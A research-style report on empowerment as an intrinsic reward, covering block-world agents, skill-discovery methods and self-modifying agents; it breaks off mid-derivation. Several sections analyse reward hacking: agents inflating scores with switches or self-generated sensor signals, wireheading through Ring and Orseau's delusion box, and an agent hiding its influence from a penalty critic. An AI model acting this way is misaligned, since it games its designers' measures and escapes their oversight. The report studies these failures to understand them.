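Lava kills an agent in any cell next to it. A dead agent stays where it is whatever action it tries, so its empowerment is zero. The agent needed no separate penalty for dying because it already avoided states from which it could not reach any others.

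In the second experiment, a line of lava divided a world of 5 × 6 × 5 cells, and the agent started on the smaller side. It usually picked up a block of earth one step back from the lava, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed. Nearly every agent did this straight away. The greedy rule gave the agents no plan for building a bridge, but picking up a block and placing it over the lava each raised the estimate.

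Sampling random action sequences probably helped here. An agent without a block can still fetch one, place it and cross within 15 steps, so an exact count would include much of the far side even before the agent picks up a block. But a random sequence is far more likely to get across if the agent is already holding one. Picking up a block can therefore raise the estimate by more than it raises the true number of places within reach.

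The third experiment started with lava in one corner of an 8 × 3 × 7 world and the agent in another. The lava was uncontained and above ground level, and it spread every five turns. At first the agent moved to the middle and wandered around, able to reach roughly 55 to 65 locations whichever action it took. From about turn 10, the lava began to reduce that number.

After that, the runs went in three directions:

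- Most often, the agent put down a block at the level of the lava and stood on it. This island was sometimes a single block, on which the agent then did nothing at all.
- The next most common response was to dig a hole, cover it with a block and excavate tunnels underneath. The estimate fell sharply when the agent dropped into the hole, then recovered as it dug. It ended up higher than on the island.
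- In other runs, the agent stopped the lava with a dam and a trench, usually by adding to blocks it had already moved, and kept a small area of dry ground.

All the runs had the same starting position and controller, so they differed only because the agent sampled different action sequences. No agent died in about 50 trials. The agent on a one-block island could probably have done better underground, but the greedy rule doesn't let it deliberately accept a temporary loss to get there.

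### Which of these gains were real

The agent in this world cannot raise its estimate by counting places it can't reach, because its model is exact and it counts a location only after finding a sequence of actions that leads there. Sampling can miss some reachable places, but when the count goes up, sampling has found more places the climber can reach. The stairs let the climber visit the upper levels at any time, and the bridge gives it access to the larger bank. Both are real gains in mobility, which is what the measure stands for here.

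An agent can raise its empowerment by building a staircase or, as in the maze described earlier, by moving to a central cell. Formally, these are the same kind of change, since each replaces one state of the world with another. To tell them apart, the 2014 researchers suggest removing the agent and putting a second one somewhere in the same world. The second agent gains nothing from the first one's walk, but it can use the stairs straight away if it has a similar body.

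The researchers argue for this from the layout and give no measurements for newcomers starting in different places. They hardly needed them for the stairs, since a newcomer at the bottom can plainly climb up. Measurements would be more informative for the islands, where the gain depends mostly on standing in the right place. A newcomer who started in the lava would gain nothing from a block on the other side of the world.

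Salge and Polani had been more hopeful after their pilot, suggesting that a group of agents, each maximising its own empowerment, could rebuild a world to their common benefit, like insects building a hive. The three-body experiment qualifies this, because what one body builds can leave another worse off, and an agent that maximises only its own empowerment has no reason to avoid that.

### Places the agent could reach only once

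The non-climbing agent built nothing and would only ever visit the nine cells on the surface. Counting only those cells would give an empowerment of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, but the agent's estimated empowerment was well above that.

But the agent could also dig by taking the block under its feet, falling one level, destroying the block it took, and repeating. Walking to a corner takes two steps and digging from there to the bottom takes nine, so all 45 cells below the surface are within the 15-step horizon. An exact count gives 54 places, or about 5.8 bits. The 1,000 samples included most of them.

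The agent can't climb, so when it drops a level it loses all nine surface cells for good. At the bottom it can reach at most nine places, even after clearing all the earth around it. Digging therefore lowers its score, and a controller that maximises the score keeps it on the surface, where the places below still count because it hasn't gone to any of them.

The agent could go to any one of the 45 places and did nothing to inflate the number, so this is not gaming in the strict sense. But a designer who reads 5.8 bits as a measure of how freely the agent can move would be badly misled, because a flyer that can visit 54 places in any order, as often as it likes, gets the same score as an agent that can go down once and never come back.

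An optimiser could exploit this. Suppose a designer rewards the non-climber for a high score and lets it choose between two platforms. One has 20 cells, and the other has nine cells above a deep pit with 45 places in it. The second platform scores higher, although it gives the agent less than half as much room to walk around.

Counting only locations makes this worse in the lava worlds, because a sequence that ends with the agent walking up to the lava and dying still ends at a location. The score therefore includes some places the agent can reach only by dying there. The agents did not go to those places, because the next state would have scored zero.

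### Counting only the places an agent can return from

A repair already existed. In 2009, Kim and Polani, in *Exploring Empowerment as a Basis for Quantifying Sustainability*, proposed counting only the states from which the agent can get back to where it started. For a world without chance, they define the sustainable empowerment of a state s as

Eₙ^sust(s) = log₂ (number of states s′ such that s′ is within n steps of s, and s is within n steps of s′)

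Their example is a robot that can travel a distance d on one battery charge. It can reach anything up to d from its charging station, but it has to turn back by d/2 to recharge. With a ten-step battery on an open grid, the robot can reach 221 cells, or 7.8 bits. Only 61 of them are close enough for a return trip, which gives 5.9 bits.

They also simulated a landscape with a ridge, where an agent could always step down but could climb only gentle slopes. Ordinary seven-step empowerment was highest on the ridge, where the agent could go down either side. Sustainable empowerment there was more than 2 bits below its maximum, because the agent couldn't climb back from most of the places it could reach. Applied to the agent's position in the block world, the same rule would count the non-climber's nine surface cells, for a score of 3.2 bits. It would also exclude places where the agent dies on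 arrival.

The repair changes the score of each state but doesn't forbid irreversible actions. An agent that maximised sustainable empowerment and could plan far enough ahead would have a reason to leave the ridge for the plain below, where it has more places it can return from, even though it could never go back to the ridge. Making an agent avoid irreversible actions requires a separate rule about the actions themselves.

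Kim and Polani's definition also excludes options that are valuable because people use them once. They contrast a telegraph, which can send any number of messages, with a signal flare, which sends one. Under their definition, the flare adds nothing, even for someone lost at sea. The same is true of a fire door that locks behind the person leaving, or any other one-way escape from a place about to become deadly.

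The count can also leave out states that take a long time to return from. On the hill that Ji and colleagues describe, going down is easier than coming up. If an agent can reach the bottom in 5 steps but needs 20 to climb back, a 15-step horizon excludes the bottom from the count, even though the agent could return given more time. A longer horizon fixes this case, but in a small world it eventually gives all the sustainable states similar counts.

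The definition also doesn't specify what the agent has to return to. Kim and Polani discuss one version in which the agent has to restore the whole environment and another in which it only has to get back to the same sensor reading. In the block world, the first version would exclude every outcome that involves destroying a block, including a tunnel that the agent could walk through forever. While lava was spreading, no outcome would qualify, because the dry ground of 15 steps ago would be gone whatever the agent did. The second version would accept the tunnel, since the agent can walk back to where it started, but it would also ignore damage that doesn't affect the agent's route. Kim and Polani tested only landscapes that never change, where these problems don't arise.

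They describe reversibility as a fairly rigid condition and suggest that the average length of the way back might be a more flexible measure. This would distinguish a short return from a long one, but a flare has no way back to measure. It might be fairer to report both how many places an agent can reach and how many of those it can return from.

### How comparing locations decides what the agent builds

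The climber built stairs because the measure counted only its location. If the researchers had compared the whole arrangement of blocks instead, the measure would have rewarded building quite different things.

Suppose the agent stands on flat ground with a block in its inventory and free cells on all four sides and above. It can stay put or move in four directions, so after one step it can be in five places, which gives 2.3 bits of empowerment. It can also place the block in any of the five free cells or destroy it. If the arrangement of blocks counts too, there are 11 distinguishable outcomes, or about 3.5 bits, and six of them differ only in what happened to the block.

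The number of possible arrangements grows enormously over 15 steps, so an agent could get a very high score by moving earth around, as the robot in the opening example could with its panel of lamps. The flyer would also have less reason to clear its world, because each block it destroyed would leave it one fewer thing to rearrange.

Comparing locations prevents this, because the arrangement of the blocks then matters only if it affects where the agent can go. A pile of earth adds to the score only if it works as a step, a bridge or a wall. The researchers acknowledge that this choice directs the agent towards mobility. They suggest that sensors for nearby blocks could lead it to build a wider variety of structures, and mention earlier simulations in which agents that sensed how many others were around them formed clusters, since an isolated agent would always have had the same reading.

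So these experiments are weaker evidence for a task-independent drive than they first appear. The agent had no goal, but the people who set it up had already decided that getting around was what mattered. That seems sensible for an agent with legs, but a location count would not help a designer who cared about storing food or sending messages. Because of that choice, the absence of pointless building in these worlds is also little evidence of what the same controller would do with richer sensors.

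### What 1,000 random samples miss

A random sequence of actions does not reach every place equally often. As the appendix to *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* points out, random actions reach all the possible end states equally often only in special cases, such as when every sequence ends somewhere different. A place that many sequences lead to turns up quickly, while one that requires a particular series of moves may never turn up at all. If a random sequence ends at place s with probability p(s), the chance of missing that place in m samples is (1 − p(s))ᵐ. With N places in reach, the expected number found is therefore about

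N − Σ (1 − p(s))ᵐ

The 2014 researchers tried this with ten places. When all ten are equally likely, 50 samples include an average of 9.9 of them. If one place has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, 50 samples include an average of only about 4.6. The agent can reach all ten places in both cases, so its true empowerment is 3.3 bits, but an estimate based on 4.6 places is 2.2 bits.

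An agent can therefore raise its estimate without gaining any new places, by making existing places easier to reach by chance. This is gaming if the measure is meant only to count places. The researchers see it as a useful side effect, since a place with several routes to it stays within reach when one route closes. This is a fair point, as a second staircase to the same floor is useful in a fire. But how much the estimate rewards easy access depends on the number of samples, which nobody chose for that purpose.

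Sampling also makes the agent more sensitive to what is close by. It may never discover places at the far edge of its horizon, in which case it won't react to losing them. The researchers count this as an advantage too, because nearby threats are usually more urgent.

More seriously, an agent may miss a large real gain. If reaching a new region requires starting with four particular actions in order, a random sequence will start that way about once in 20,736 tries. An agent that samples 1,000 sequences would miss the region about 95% of the time.

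*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) tested a case like this. The agent stood on a small platform surrounded by lava, and only had to walk across an existing narrow bridge to reach a much larger area. With a horizon of ten steps and up to 10,000 simulated actions for the decision, the random-sampling agent headed for the bridge in 2% of runs.

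Their alternative builds a tree of action sequences and searches more from first moves that have led to new places. This alone hardly helped, and the success rate stayed below 5%. Most of the improvement came from two further changes: trying all twelve actions at the end of each sequence, and counting the places the agent passed through as well as where it ended up. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the second change gives a slightly different quantity from ordinary empowerment. With both changes and an extra preference for moves that open up places no other move has reached, the agent headed for the bridge in 52% of runs.

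## Agents that learn distinguishable skills

The agent in the block world had an exact model of its surroundings and simulated 1,000 action sequences before every move. A robot that sees through a camera has no such model, and it could receive too many different images to list. Starting in 2015, researchers addressed this by training a neural network to guess what the agent had set out to do from what the agent ends up seeing. If the network guesses well, the agent's choices must be making a visible difference. Some agents rewarded for making these guesses accurate have learned to run, flip and push blocks without being given a task. Others have learned only to hold slightly different poses, because the network can identify the agent's choice from the pose alone.

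### Rewarding an agent for being easy to read

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende, estimates empowerment with a bound on mutual information that Barber and Agakov had derived earlier. Mohamed and Rezende applied it to sequences of actions, but it is easier to follow for skills. A skill Z is a label that the agent receives at the start of an episode, such as a number from 1 to 8, and the agent's behaviour can depend on it. If S is a state the agent later reaches, then

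I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

The first term is easy, because the designer decides how often to hand out each skill. The second is the uncertainty about the skill that remains for someone who sees the state. Computing it requires p(z | s), the true probability that the agent was using skill z given that it reached s, which nobody knows. So the designer trains a network, here called the critic, to output an estimate q(z | s). On average, a wrong estimate gives a lower log probability to the skill actually in use than the true probabilities would:

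E[log q(z | s)] ≤ E[log p(z | s)] = −H(Z | S)

Substituting this into the first equation gives the bound:

I(Z; S) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z | s)]

E is the average over the skills and states that the agent's behaviour produces. The two sides are equal if the critic's estimate is exact, and the worse the estimate, the further the right-hand side falls below the true value. The right-hand side doesn't contain the world's transition probabilities, so the agent can estimate it by acting and recording what happens.

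Each visit to a state then earns the agent a reward of

r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

With eight equally likely skills, the second term always contributes 3 bits. If the critic is certain of the right skill, the reward is 3 bits. The reward falls to 2 bits if the critic gives the right skill a probability of 1/2, and to 0 at 1/8, which is chance. If the critic is confidently wrong and gives the right skill a probability of 1/64, the reward is −3 bits. After each episode, the critic trains to identify the skill from the states the agent visited, and the agent trains to reach states that earn more reward. The average reward is the lower bound.

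### Controlling digits and blocks

The early definition of empowerment has the agent fix its actions in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) lets each skill react to what happens along the way, which makes a large difference in a noisy world. In a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms, where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step, an agent that committed to 25 actions in advance could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 places. An agent that adjusted its actions along the way could reach 45.9. The larger number is the fairer measure, since a person crossing a city can also reach many more places if she can see where she is going.

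Their digit world tested whether the method could find a small amount of control in a very complicated picture. The agent saw two handwritten digits side by side and could raise or lower either digit by one or leave both alone. After each action, the program randomly chose a new handwritten example of each digit. There were 60,000², or 3.6 billion, possible images, but only 100 pairs of digits. Because the digits wrap around from 9 to 0, ten steps are just enough to reach any pair. After training, the agent's estimated empowerment was 4.6 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). This corresponds to e^4.6, or about 99.5 states out of 100.

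The handwriting therefore added almost nothing to the score, although it accounted for nearly all the variety in the images. In a separate test, Gregor and colleagues added two randomly moving objects to the four-room world. The agent could see the objects but not affect them, and it reached the same empowerment as it did without them.

In a third world, the agent could push three blocks around a six-by-six grid. It first learned to go to different places and later to move the blocks, and its estimated empowerment reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 states. The agent's own position could account for at most 3.6 nats, because it had only 36 cells to stand in, so about half of the score came from how it could arrange the blocks. The agent did have this control, but the score would be about twice as high as it should be for a designer interested only in mobility.

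### Skills that differ only in a pose

*Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), changed Variational Intrinsic Control in several ways. DIAYN's critic predicts the skill from every state along the way instead of only the last one, and the method samples all skills equally often. Variational Intrinsic Control can learn which skills to use. In the paper's tests, it increasingly chose the ones that were already distinct, so the others got no practice and the agent ended up with only a handful.

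They also knew that skills can be distinguishable without being different in any way that matters. Their remedy was to reward each skill for acting as randomly as possible:

F = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

The last term, which has a weight of 0.1, is the randomness of the actions within a skill. A skill that acts randomly has to keep well away from the states that other skills use, or it will stray into them and make it harder for the critic to tell the skills apart.

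The agents learned a range of movements without being given a task. A simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot called Ant learned to jump and to walk in several kinds of curve, but never in a straight line.

But randomness pushes skills apart only until they stop overlapping, and mutual information doesn't measure distance. Multiplying every coordinate in the agent's readings by a thousand leaves the score unchanged, because each reading still points to the same skill. Belikov gives the example of an agent that starts at the centre of a circle and can move anywhere inside it. The agent can make its skills distinguishable by dividing the circle into slices and taking one small step into a different slice for each skill. Eight steps of a centimetre in different directions score 3 bits, the same as eight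 journeys of a kilometre. Sensor noise would give the agent a reason to go further, but in a simulator the readings can stop overlapping after a very short distance.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) found this on Ant in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. They trained versions of DIAYN and a similar method, DADS, in which a skill is a pair of numbers instead of a label. The agents mostly took up different postures on the spot, and using five numbers instead of two didn't help. Park and colleagues point out that the critic can identify the skill directly from the robot's joint angles. Both methods did learn to travel when the researchers restricted the critic or its equivalent to the robot's position and made it harder for the robot's actions to depend on where it was. Restricting the critic to position is the same kind of choice that made the block-world agent build staircases,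 because the designer decides that location matters.

The 2018 agents walked, so DIAYN does not always produce agents that stay in place. The two sets of experiments used different kinds of skill and processed the robot's readings differently. But the later result shows that some agents earn a high reward without going anywhere.

### Paying for distance

The replacement that Park and colleagues proposed, called LSD, treats each skill z as a direction. A network φ turns the agent's state into a short list of numbers, and the agent earns a reward for moving those numbers in the direction of its skill between the first state of an episode, s₀, and the last, s_T:

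reward = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

Without the constraint on the right, training could raise the reward without limit by making φ's outputs larger, even if the agent never moved. The constraint prevents φ's output from changing by more than the state does, so a large reward requires a large change in the state.

Park and colleagues compared the methods by dividing the ground into unit squares and counting how many the robot entered over 200 episodes, averaged over eight training runs. On both Ant and a simulated humanoid, LSD covered more ground than every other method they tried, including the versions that had help from the designers. Its skills could also take the robot to a series of goals without further training.

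LSD's reward needed a second change to work with numbered skills. Four such skills are usually written as the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. If the agent goes to the same place 20 units away whatever its skill, φ can represent the trip as (10, 10, 10, 10), which satisfies the constraint and earns a reward of 10 for every skill. Park and colleagues prevented this by shifting the directions so that they average to zero, so taking the same trip for every skill earns nothing on average.

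Distance between states also makes little sense for camera images. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead measures distance as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. In practice, φ's output can change by at most 1 between states that are one step apart. The paper tests METRA in five environments and reports that it was the first method to learn varied ways of moving a simulated quadruped and humanoid from images without any task reward.

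METRA's success may, however, come from how it limits what φ can learn, rather than from avoiding mutual information. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) cites later work showing that METRA's objective is equivalent to one based on mutual information.

### A door and ten light switches

Suppose an agent in a workshop has time for one job. It can unlock a door to a corridor with eight rooms, or wire up ten light switches on the workshop wall. If its horizon is long enough to use either, the door gives it log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, so they give it 10 bits, and an agent that maximises empowerment will wire up the switches.

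With more time, the agent could do both and have 13 bits. But it could also reach 13 bits by adding three more switches, without ever leaving the workshop. The lamp panel in the opening example already existed, whereas this agent can keep making new features to control as long as it has wire. If the designer wanted an agent prepared for whatever task comes next, this agent has gamed the measure.

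Fixing the number of skills limits this problem but doesn't solve it. An agent with eight skills can score at most 3 bits, and it can earn them either by visiting eight different rooms or by setting three switches in eight different ways. The reward doesn't favour the rooms, and flicking a switch is easier to learn. If the designer provides 1,024 skills, the agent can't make them all distinguishable by room alone, so it needs the switches to reach 10 bits.

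Rewarding distance helps in some cases. Suppose the state records each lamp as 0 or 1 and the agent's position in metres. Turning on all ten lamps changes the state by √10, or about 3.2, while going to a room 20 metres away changes it by 20, so LSD would favour the room. If the designer had recorded position in kilometres, the room would be only 0.02 units away and LSD would favour the lamps. METRA doesn't depend on units, but it can still favour a pointless chore because the chore takes a long time. Turning on ten lamps one at a time takes ten steps, which makes that outcome further away than a room the agent can walk to in five.

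Belikov thinks the problem affects all rewards of this kind and that changes to the agent probably can't solve it. He describes an agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings, a failure he calls "camping on a toy", and another that fills a notebook with random symbols. He proposes changing the environment so that every action uses energy and a tired agent's actions become unreliable. An agent that never left its switch would then lose control of it. This is sensible, but he hasn't tested it, and it seems to give the agent a reason to find food and return to the switch rather than to do anything more useful.

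### What drops out of the objective

There is a type of feature that empowerment does ignore, and Bastankhah and colleagues prove a theorem about it. They split the state of the world into three parts:

- y is whatever the agent's actions can affect, such as its position.
- w is out of the agent's control but affects y. A power cut that stops the agent's motors would be an example.
- e is out of the agent's control and has no effect on y, like the weather outside a sealed building.

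In symbols, with a prime marking the next step,

p(y′, w′, e′ | y, w, e, a) = p(y′ | y, w, a) × p(w′ | w) × p(e′ | e)

The theorem shows that an agent can maximise empowerment using only policies that ignore e. In outline, if e is the weather, the agent can't change it, so the weather by itself carries no information about which skill the agent is using. Reacting to the weather doesn't help either, because for any policy that does so, another policy produces the same range of controllable results while ignoring the weather.

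"At least one" is an important qualification, because an agent's skills can depend on the state without lowering its score. Suppose an agent controls a single lamp and has two skills. The first turns the lamp on if it is raining and off if it is dry, and the second does the opposite. Anyone who can see both the lamp and the weather can tell which skill the agent is using, so these skills score 1 bit, the same as "on" and "off". To rule this out, Bastankhah and colleagues assume that, among policies with the same results, the agent uses one whose actions depend as little as possible on the state. They also assume that the critic keeps only the information it needs to identify the skill.

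Their experiments suggest that agents often come close to this without being forced to. They used METRA in a maze, on Ant and in a simulated kitchen seen through a camera, and added random features that the agent could observe but not affect. The learned representations were roughly a thousand times or more as sensitive to the real features as to the random ones. In the maze, this held even with much larger networks.

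The light switches are a different matter. The agent's actions affect them, so they belong in y, and the theorem doesn't say anything about whether anyone cares about a feature in y. If P is the agent's position, L is the pattern of lamps and W is the weather, the score splits up as

I(Z; P, L, W) = I(Z; P) + I(Z; L | P) + I(Z; W | P, L)

When skills don't depend on the weather, the last term is zero, but the middle term can still be as large as 10 bits. Random pictures on a television also still count toward the score if the agent triggers them.

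The same paper also shows that if the controllable part of the world is deterministic and well enough connected, the critic's representation of final states must distinguish any two that differ in y or w. It would therefore have to keep every pattern of lamps. Bastankhah and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a later task might depend on any of these features, and an agent that had discarded one would have to learn it again. That is reasonable for a robot that might later have to operate the lamps, but it also means that the objective can't be expected to discard them by itself.

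A designer might discard anything that doesn't affect something else. This would remove the lamps, but also a finished painting or a letter nobody has opened yet.

### What a lower bound protects against

The bound does prevent one kind of gaming. For the one-step version, Belikov writes out the full chain, which in this report's terms is

average reward ≤ effective empowerment ≤ empowerment

The agent's average reward can't exceed the information its choices actually carry, however bad the critic is. An agent that seeks out states where the critic makes mistakes will, on average, only lose reward. This is an advantage over an estimate that can be too high in some places.

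This guarantee holds only for fresh experience, though, and a critic can score much higher on the data it was trained on. Suppose an agent has eight skills, all of which leave it standing in front of a screen of static. No two screens are alike, so a large enough critic can memorise which skill went with each one. Its score on the training data would then be the full 3 bits, although the true value is zero. On new screens it would usually assign a high probability to the wrong skill, and the average reward would fall below zero, but a designer who checked the score only on the training data would not notice.

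The bound can also be much looser in some places than in others. Gregor and colleagues gave this as the reason their first algorithm explored poorly. When the agent reaches somewhere new, the critic hasn't learned to recognise skills there, so the reward is low and the agent learns to stay away. If the critic can recover all 3 bits that a familiar room offers but only 2 of the 6 bits that a new hall offers, the agent goes back to the room. The score may also rise during training only because the critic has improved.

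Nor does every learned estimate put a bound on the right quantity. Some methods train a network to tell real pairs of situations and outcomes from shuffled ones, a technique that researchers have also used for text agents. Belikov points out that if the shuffled outcomes come from anywhere in the agent's experience, the network estimates

I(S, A; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(A; S′ | S)

Only the second term measures control. Suppose an agent is placed at random in one of eight sealed rooms. Its current room fully determines its next one, so the first term is 3 bits and the second is zero. The estimate therefore gives this trapped agent the same score as one that can choose among eight open doors. An agent trained on such an estimate may settle in a few places where the future is easy to predict. The comparison has to use outcomes that other actions could have produced from the same starting point.

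With continuous actions, even a correct value may not be safe to maximise. If the reading is the agent's action plus a fixed amount of noise, doubling the size of already large actions adds nearly 1 bit to the value each time, without limit. Mohamed and Rezende saw that their objective could grow in this way, so they limited the entropy of the actions.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe their method as a cooperative game, because the agent and the critic both do better when the skills are easy to recognise. Cooperation makes training more stable than a contest would. But it also means that the critic doesn't restrict how the agent makes its skills recognisable, so the two can settle on any code that works. In Belikov's example, a robot waves its arms in a different pattern for each skill. The patterns do carry the information, so the bound is perfectly accurate, and a better critic would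 give the same score.

Finally, a lower bound does not protect against gaming if the designer wants the score to be low. Suppose an agent is penalised for having too much influence, as measured by a critic. The agent can reduce the penalty by making its behaviour harder for the critic to identify, while keeping every option it had before. A low score might therefore mean that the agent can do very little, or that the critic has failed to identify what the agent is doing.

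## Agents that change their own sensors, actuators or model

The agents discussed so far kept the bodies and models their designers gave them. Empowerment depends on what an agent can do and what it can perceive, so an agent that can alter itself has another way to raise its score. It can add actions or sensors, feed its sensors signals it generates itself, or change the model that predicts what its actions will do. Some of these changes let the agent do more, but others raise its score while leaving it able to do no more than before, or even less.

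### Evolving a body for empowerment

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) used an evolutionary search to design sensors for an agent on an endless grid. A source at the centre gave off a signal that weakened with distance. The agent could stay put or step to a neighbouring cell. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around it and reported only which one picked up the strongest signal.

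The search began with five random layouts, added and removed detectors, and kept the five best each time. *Keep Your Options Open* defines the fitness of a layout as

F = E₄ − 0.001 × (number of detectors)

where E₄ is the agent's four-step empowerment from a given starting cell.

The best sensor design, which nobody had specified, depended on how far from the source the agent started. For agents that started up to 11 cells away, it was a compact cluster of detectors, which roughly tracked the agent's position relative to the source. From 12 cells outwards, it was an arc, which tracked only the direction of the source.

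In their 2005 companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also fixed a sensor with 16 readings and evolved the actions instead. They allowed up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells in each direction. The table gives the empowerment, in bits, of the best designs from the 2005 experiments.

| Starting cell | Evolved sensor | Evolved actions |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.32 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 4.32 | 4.00 |
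| (10, 10) | 3.91 | 4.00 |
| (20, 0) | 3.25 | 2.81 |
| (20, 10) | 2.86 | 2.81 |
| (20, 20) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

In the sensor experiment, the agent could reach the same 41 cells in four steps from every starting point. An observer who could see its exact position would calculate its empowerment as log₂ 41, or 5.36 bits, everywhere. The differences in that column come entirely from how many of the 41 outcomes the sensor could tell apart, and the top value is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, the most that 20 detectors allow. An agent that evolves from one detector to 20 therefore goes from 0 bits to as much as 4.32 without being able to reach any new cells.

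This is a real gain in perceivable influence, and it is useful in the way glasses are, since a person who can see where she has ended up can make better use of the places she can reach. But a designer who uses the number to measure mobility would wrongly conclude that the agent had become more mobile.

Changes to actuators are more likely to bring new outcomes. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) gives the example of opposable thumbs, which let humans handle a wide range of objects precisely. In the 2005 experiment, though, the sensor had only 16 possible readings, so the search could not raise the score above 4 bits. Near the source, four actions were enough to produce all 16 readings. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, four actions were enough at every starting point they tried.

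The evolved actions also varied much more from run to run than the evolved sensors did. The researchers think this is because a sensor has to fit the environment's structure, while an agent can choose its actions freely and make up for an odd set of moves. They expect less variety in real animals, whose muscles and limbs take a lot of resources to grow and maintain.

### What the charge removed

The penalty of 0.001 bits per detector was meant to favour the design with fewer detectors when two were equally good. It had little effect on useful detectors. Going from 19 distinguishable readings to 20 adds 0.074 bits, 74 times the penalty, so the cap of 20 did more to limit the sensors near the source.

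The penalty had a larger effect on the actions. Far from the source, the agent couldn't travel far enough in four steps to change the direction reading much, and the search cut its actions down to two or three. Three actions can lead to at most 15 different places in four steps, and ten well-chosen ones could lead to far more. The search gave up those places to reduce the penalty by a few thousandths of a bit, because the sensor couldn't distinguish them. If the fitness was meant to measure the agent's ability to get around, the penalty caused the search to game it.

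A penalty on sensing can also remove sensors for things the agent cannot influence. Klyubin and colleagues expect evolution to remove senses that an animal's actions never affect, because processing information uses energy. This seems dangerous, since an animal that can't influence the weather may still need to sense it to avoid freezing.

Their experiment with a Sony AIBO robot dog gives a partial answer. The dog tilted its head at random every two seconds and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, while the researchers sometimes put a book there. The dog had no way to move the book, but the book changed what tilting its head did to the reading. If K is something the agent can know about its situation, its average empowerment given that knowledge is

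E(K) = Σ p(k) E(k)

This is never lower than the empowerment of an agent that doesn't know K. The researchers evolved a two-state memory to maximise this value, using only the dog's own actions and readings. Where knowing whether the book was there would have made a significant difference, the memory usually came to track it.

They also penalised any match between the memory and the dog's random choices of action, because with only 1,000 actions such a match could occur by chance and distort the estimate. The remaining gain was real, because an agent with this memory can better predict what its actions will do. Sensing the weather could increase empowerment in the same way if cold changes what the animal's muscles can do within the horizon, but a sensor whose warnings matter only beyond the horizon would not.

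### The delusion box

An agent that controls its sensors may not need to affect anything else. Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent, and at each step the agent can give it a program that changes the incoming observation. Until then, the box passes everything through unaltered. Researchers now usually call this kind of behaviour wireheading, which *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes as manipulating the reward signal instead of doing the task.

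Ring and Orseau considered idealised agents with unlimited computing power that learn which of all computable environments they are in. They present their results as statements supported by arguments, which are less rigorous than theorems:

- A reward-seeking agent uses the box. Its reward is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does this at the latest once it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects otherwise. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.
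- A goal-seeking agent uses the box if faking the observations that satisfy its goal is quicker than achieving it. The value of success halves with each step of delay. If faking takes three steps and the real goal takes ten, any probability above 1 in 128 is enough.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets credit for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to show something predictable.
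- A knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. Something it wrote itself rules out nothing about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue that the ideal version, which already knows its environment, will not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

The reward-seeker can fake only its reward and leave its other observations intact. The other two agents that use the box have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see their real environment.

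### An empowerment maximiser with the box

Ring and Orseau did not consider an empowerment maximiser, so the derivation here is this report's own. Let O be the agent's observation, and suppose the box can show any of N observations. The agent's action A includes the program it gives the box. Whatever the agent does,

I(A; O) ≤ H(O) ≤ log₂ N

Suppose an agent can reprogram a sensor that has N possible observations. For each observation, it can write a simple program that always shows that observation. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ N, the highest value possible with that sensor, even if the agent is locked in a cell.

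An agent that maximises empowerment would go to the box if it could plan that far ahead, and would then protect it, but would not have to use it. Empowerment counts what the agent could do, so the agent gets full credit for the box even while the box passes everything through and the agent sees the world normally. The agent would have no reason to prefer one place to another as long as the box kept working.

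By contrast, the agent must keep choosing what the box shows to score log₂ N in effective empowerment. Its observations then depend entirely on its own choices and carry no information about the world. The knowledge-seeker avoids the box because it learns nothing from its own messages, but empowerment counts exactly these messages.

A much simpler device has the same effect. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that can sense every action it has taken, so it can tell all its action sequences apart and gets the same high score everywhere. With the five moves of the grid experiment, a record of the last four actions has 5⁴ = 625 possible readings, which gives a score of 9.3 bits, although the agent can reach only 41 cells. Subtracting 0.001 bits per possible reading would lower the score by only about 0.6 bits.

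The usual definition of empowerment seems to exclude a record of the agent's actions that reaches its sensors through a wire inside the robot. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, for instance, describes empowerment as information that passes from actuators to sensors through the environment. An agent could still meet this definition by writing its actions on a wall and looking at them. The 2005 companion paper used a looser definition, which explicitly allowed the agent's memory to count as part of what it reads.

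### A display in front of the camera

Suppose the robot with four open doors fixes an 8-bit display, which can show 256 patterns, in front of its camera. It had 2 bits of empowerment over one step. How much it gains depends on how the display is set up:

- If the display fills only a corner of the view and the robot can change it while walking, there are 4 × 256 = 1,024 outcomes. The robot has 10 bits, a gain of 8.
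- If each step allows either a move or a new pattern, there are 4 + 256 = 260 outcomes, or 8.02 bits.
- If the display covers the whole view, the robot has 8 bits but can no longer see which door it went through.

The gain can't exceed 8 bits. With X for the robot's place and D for the display,

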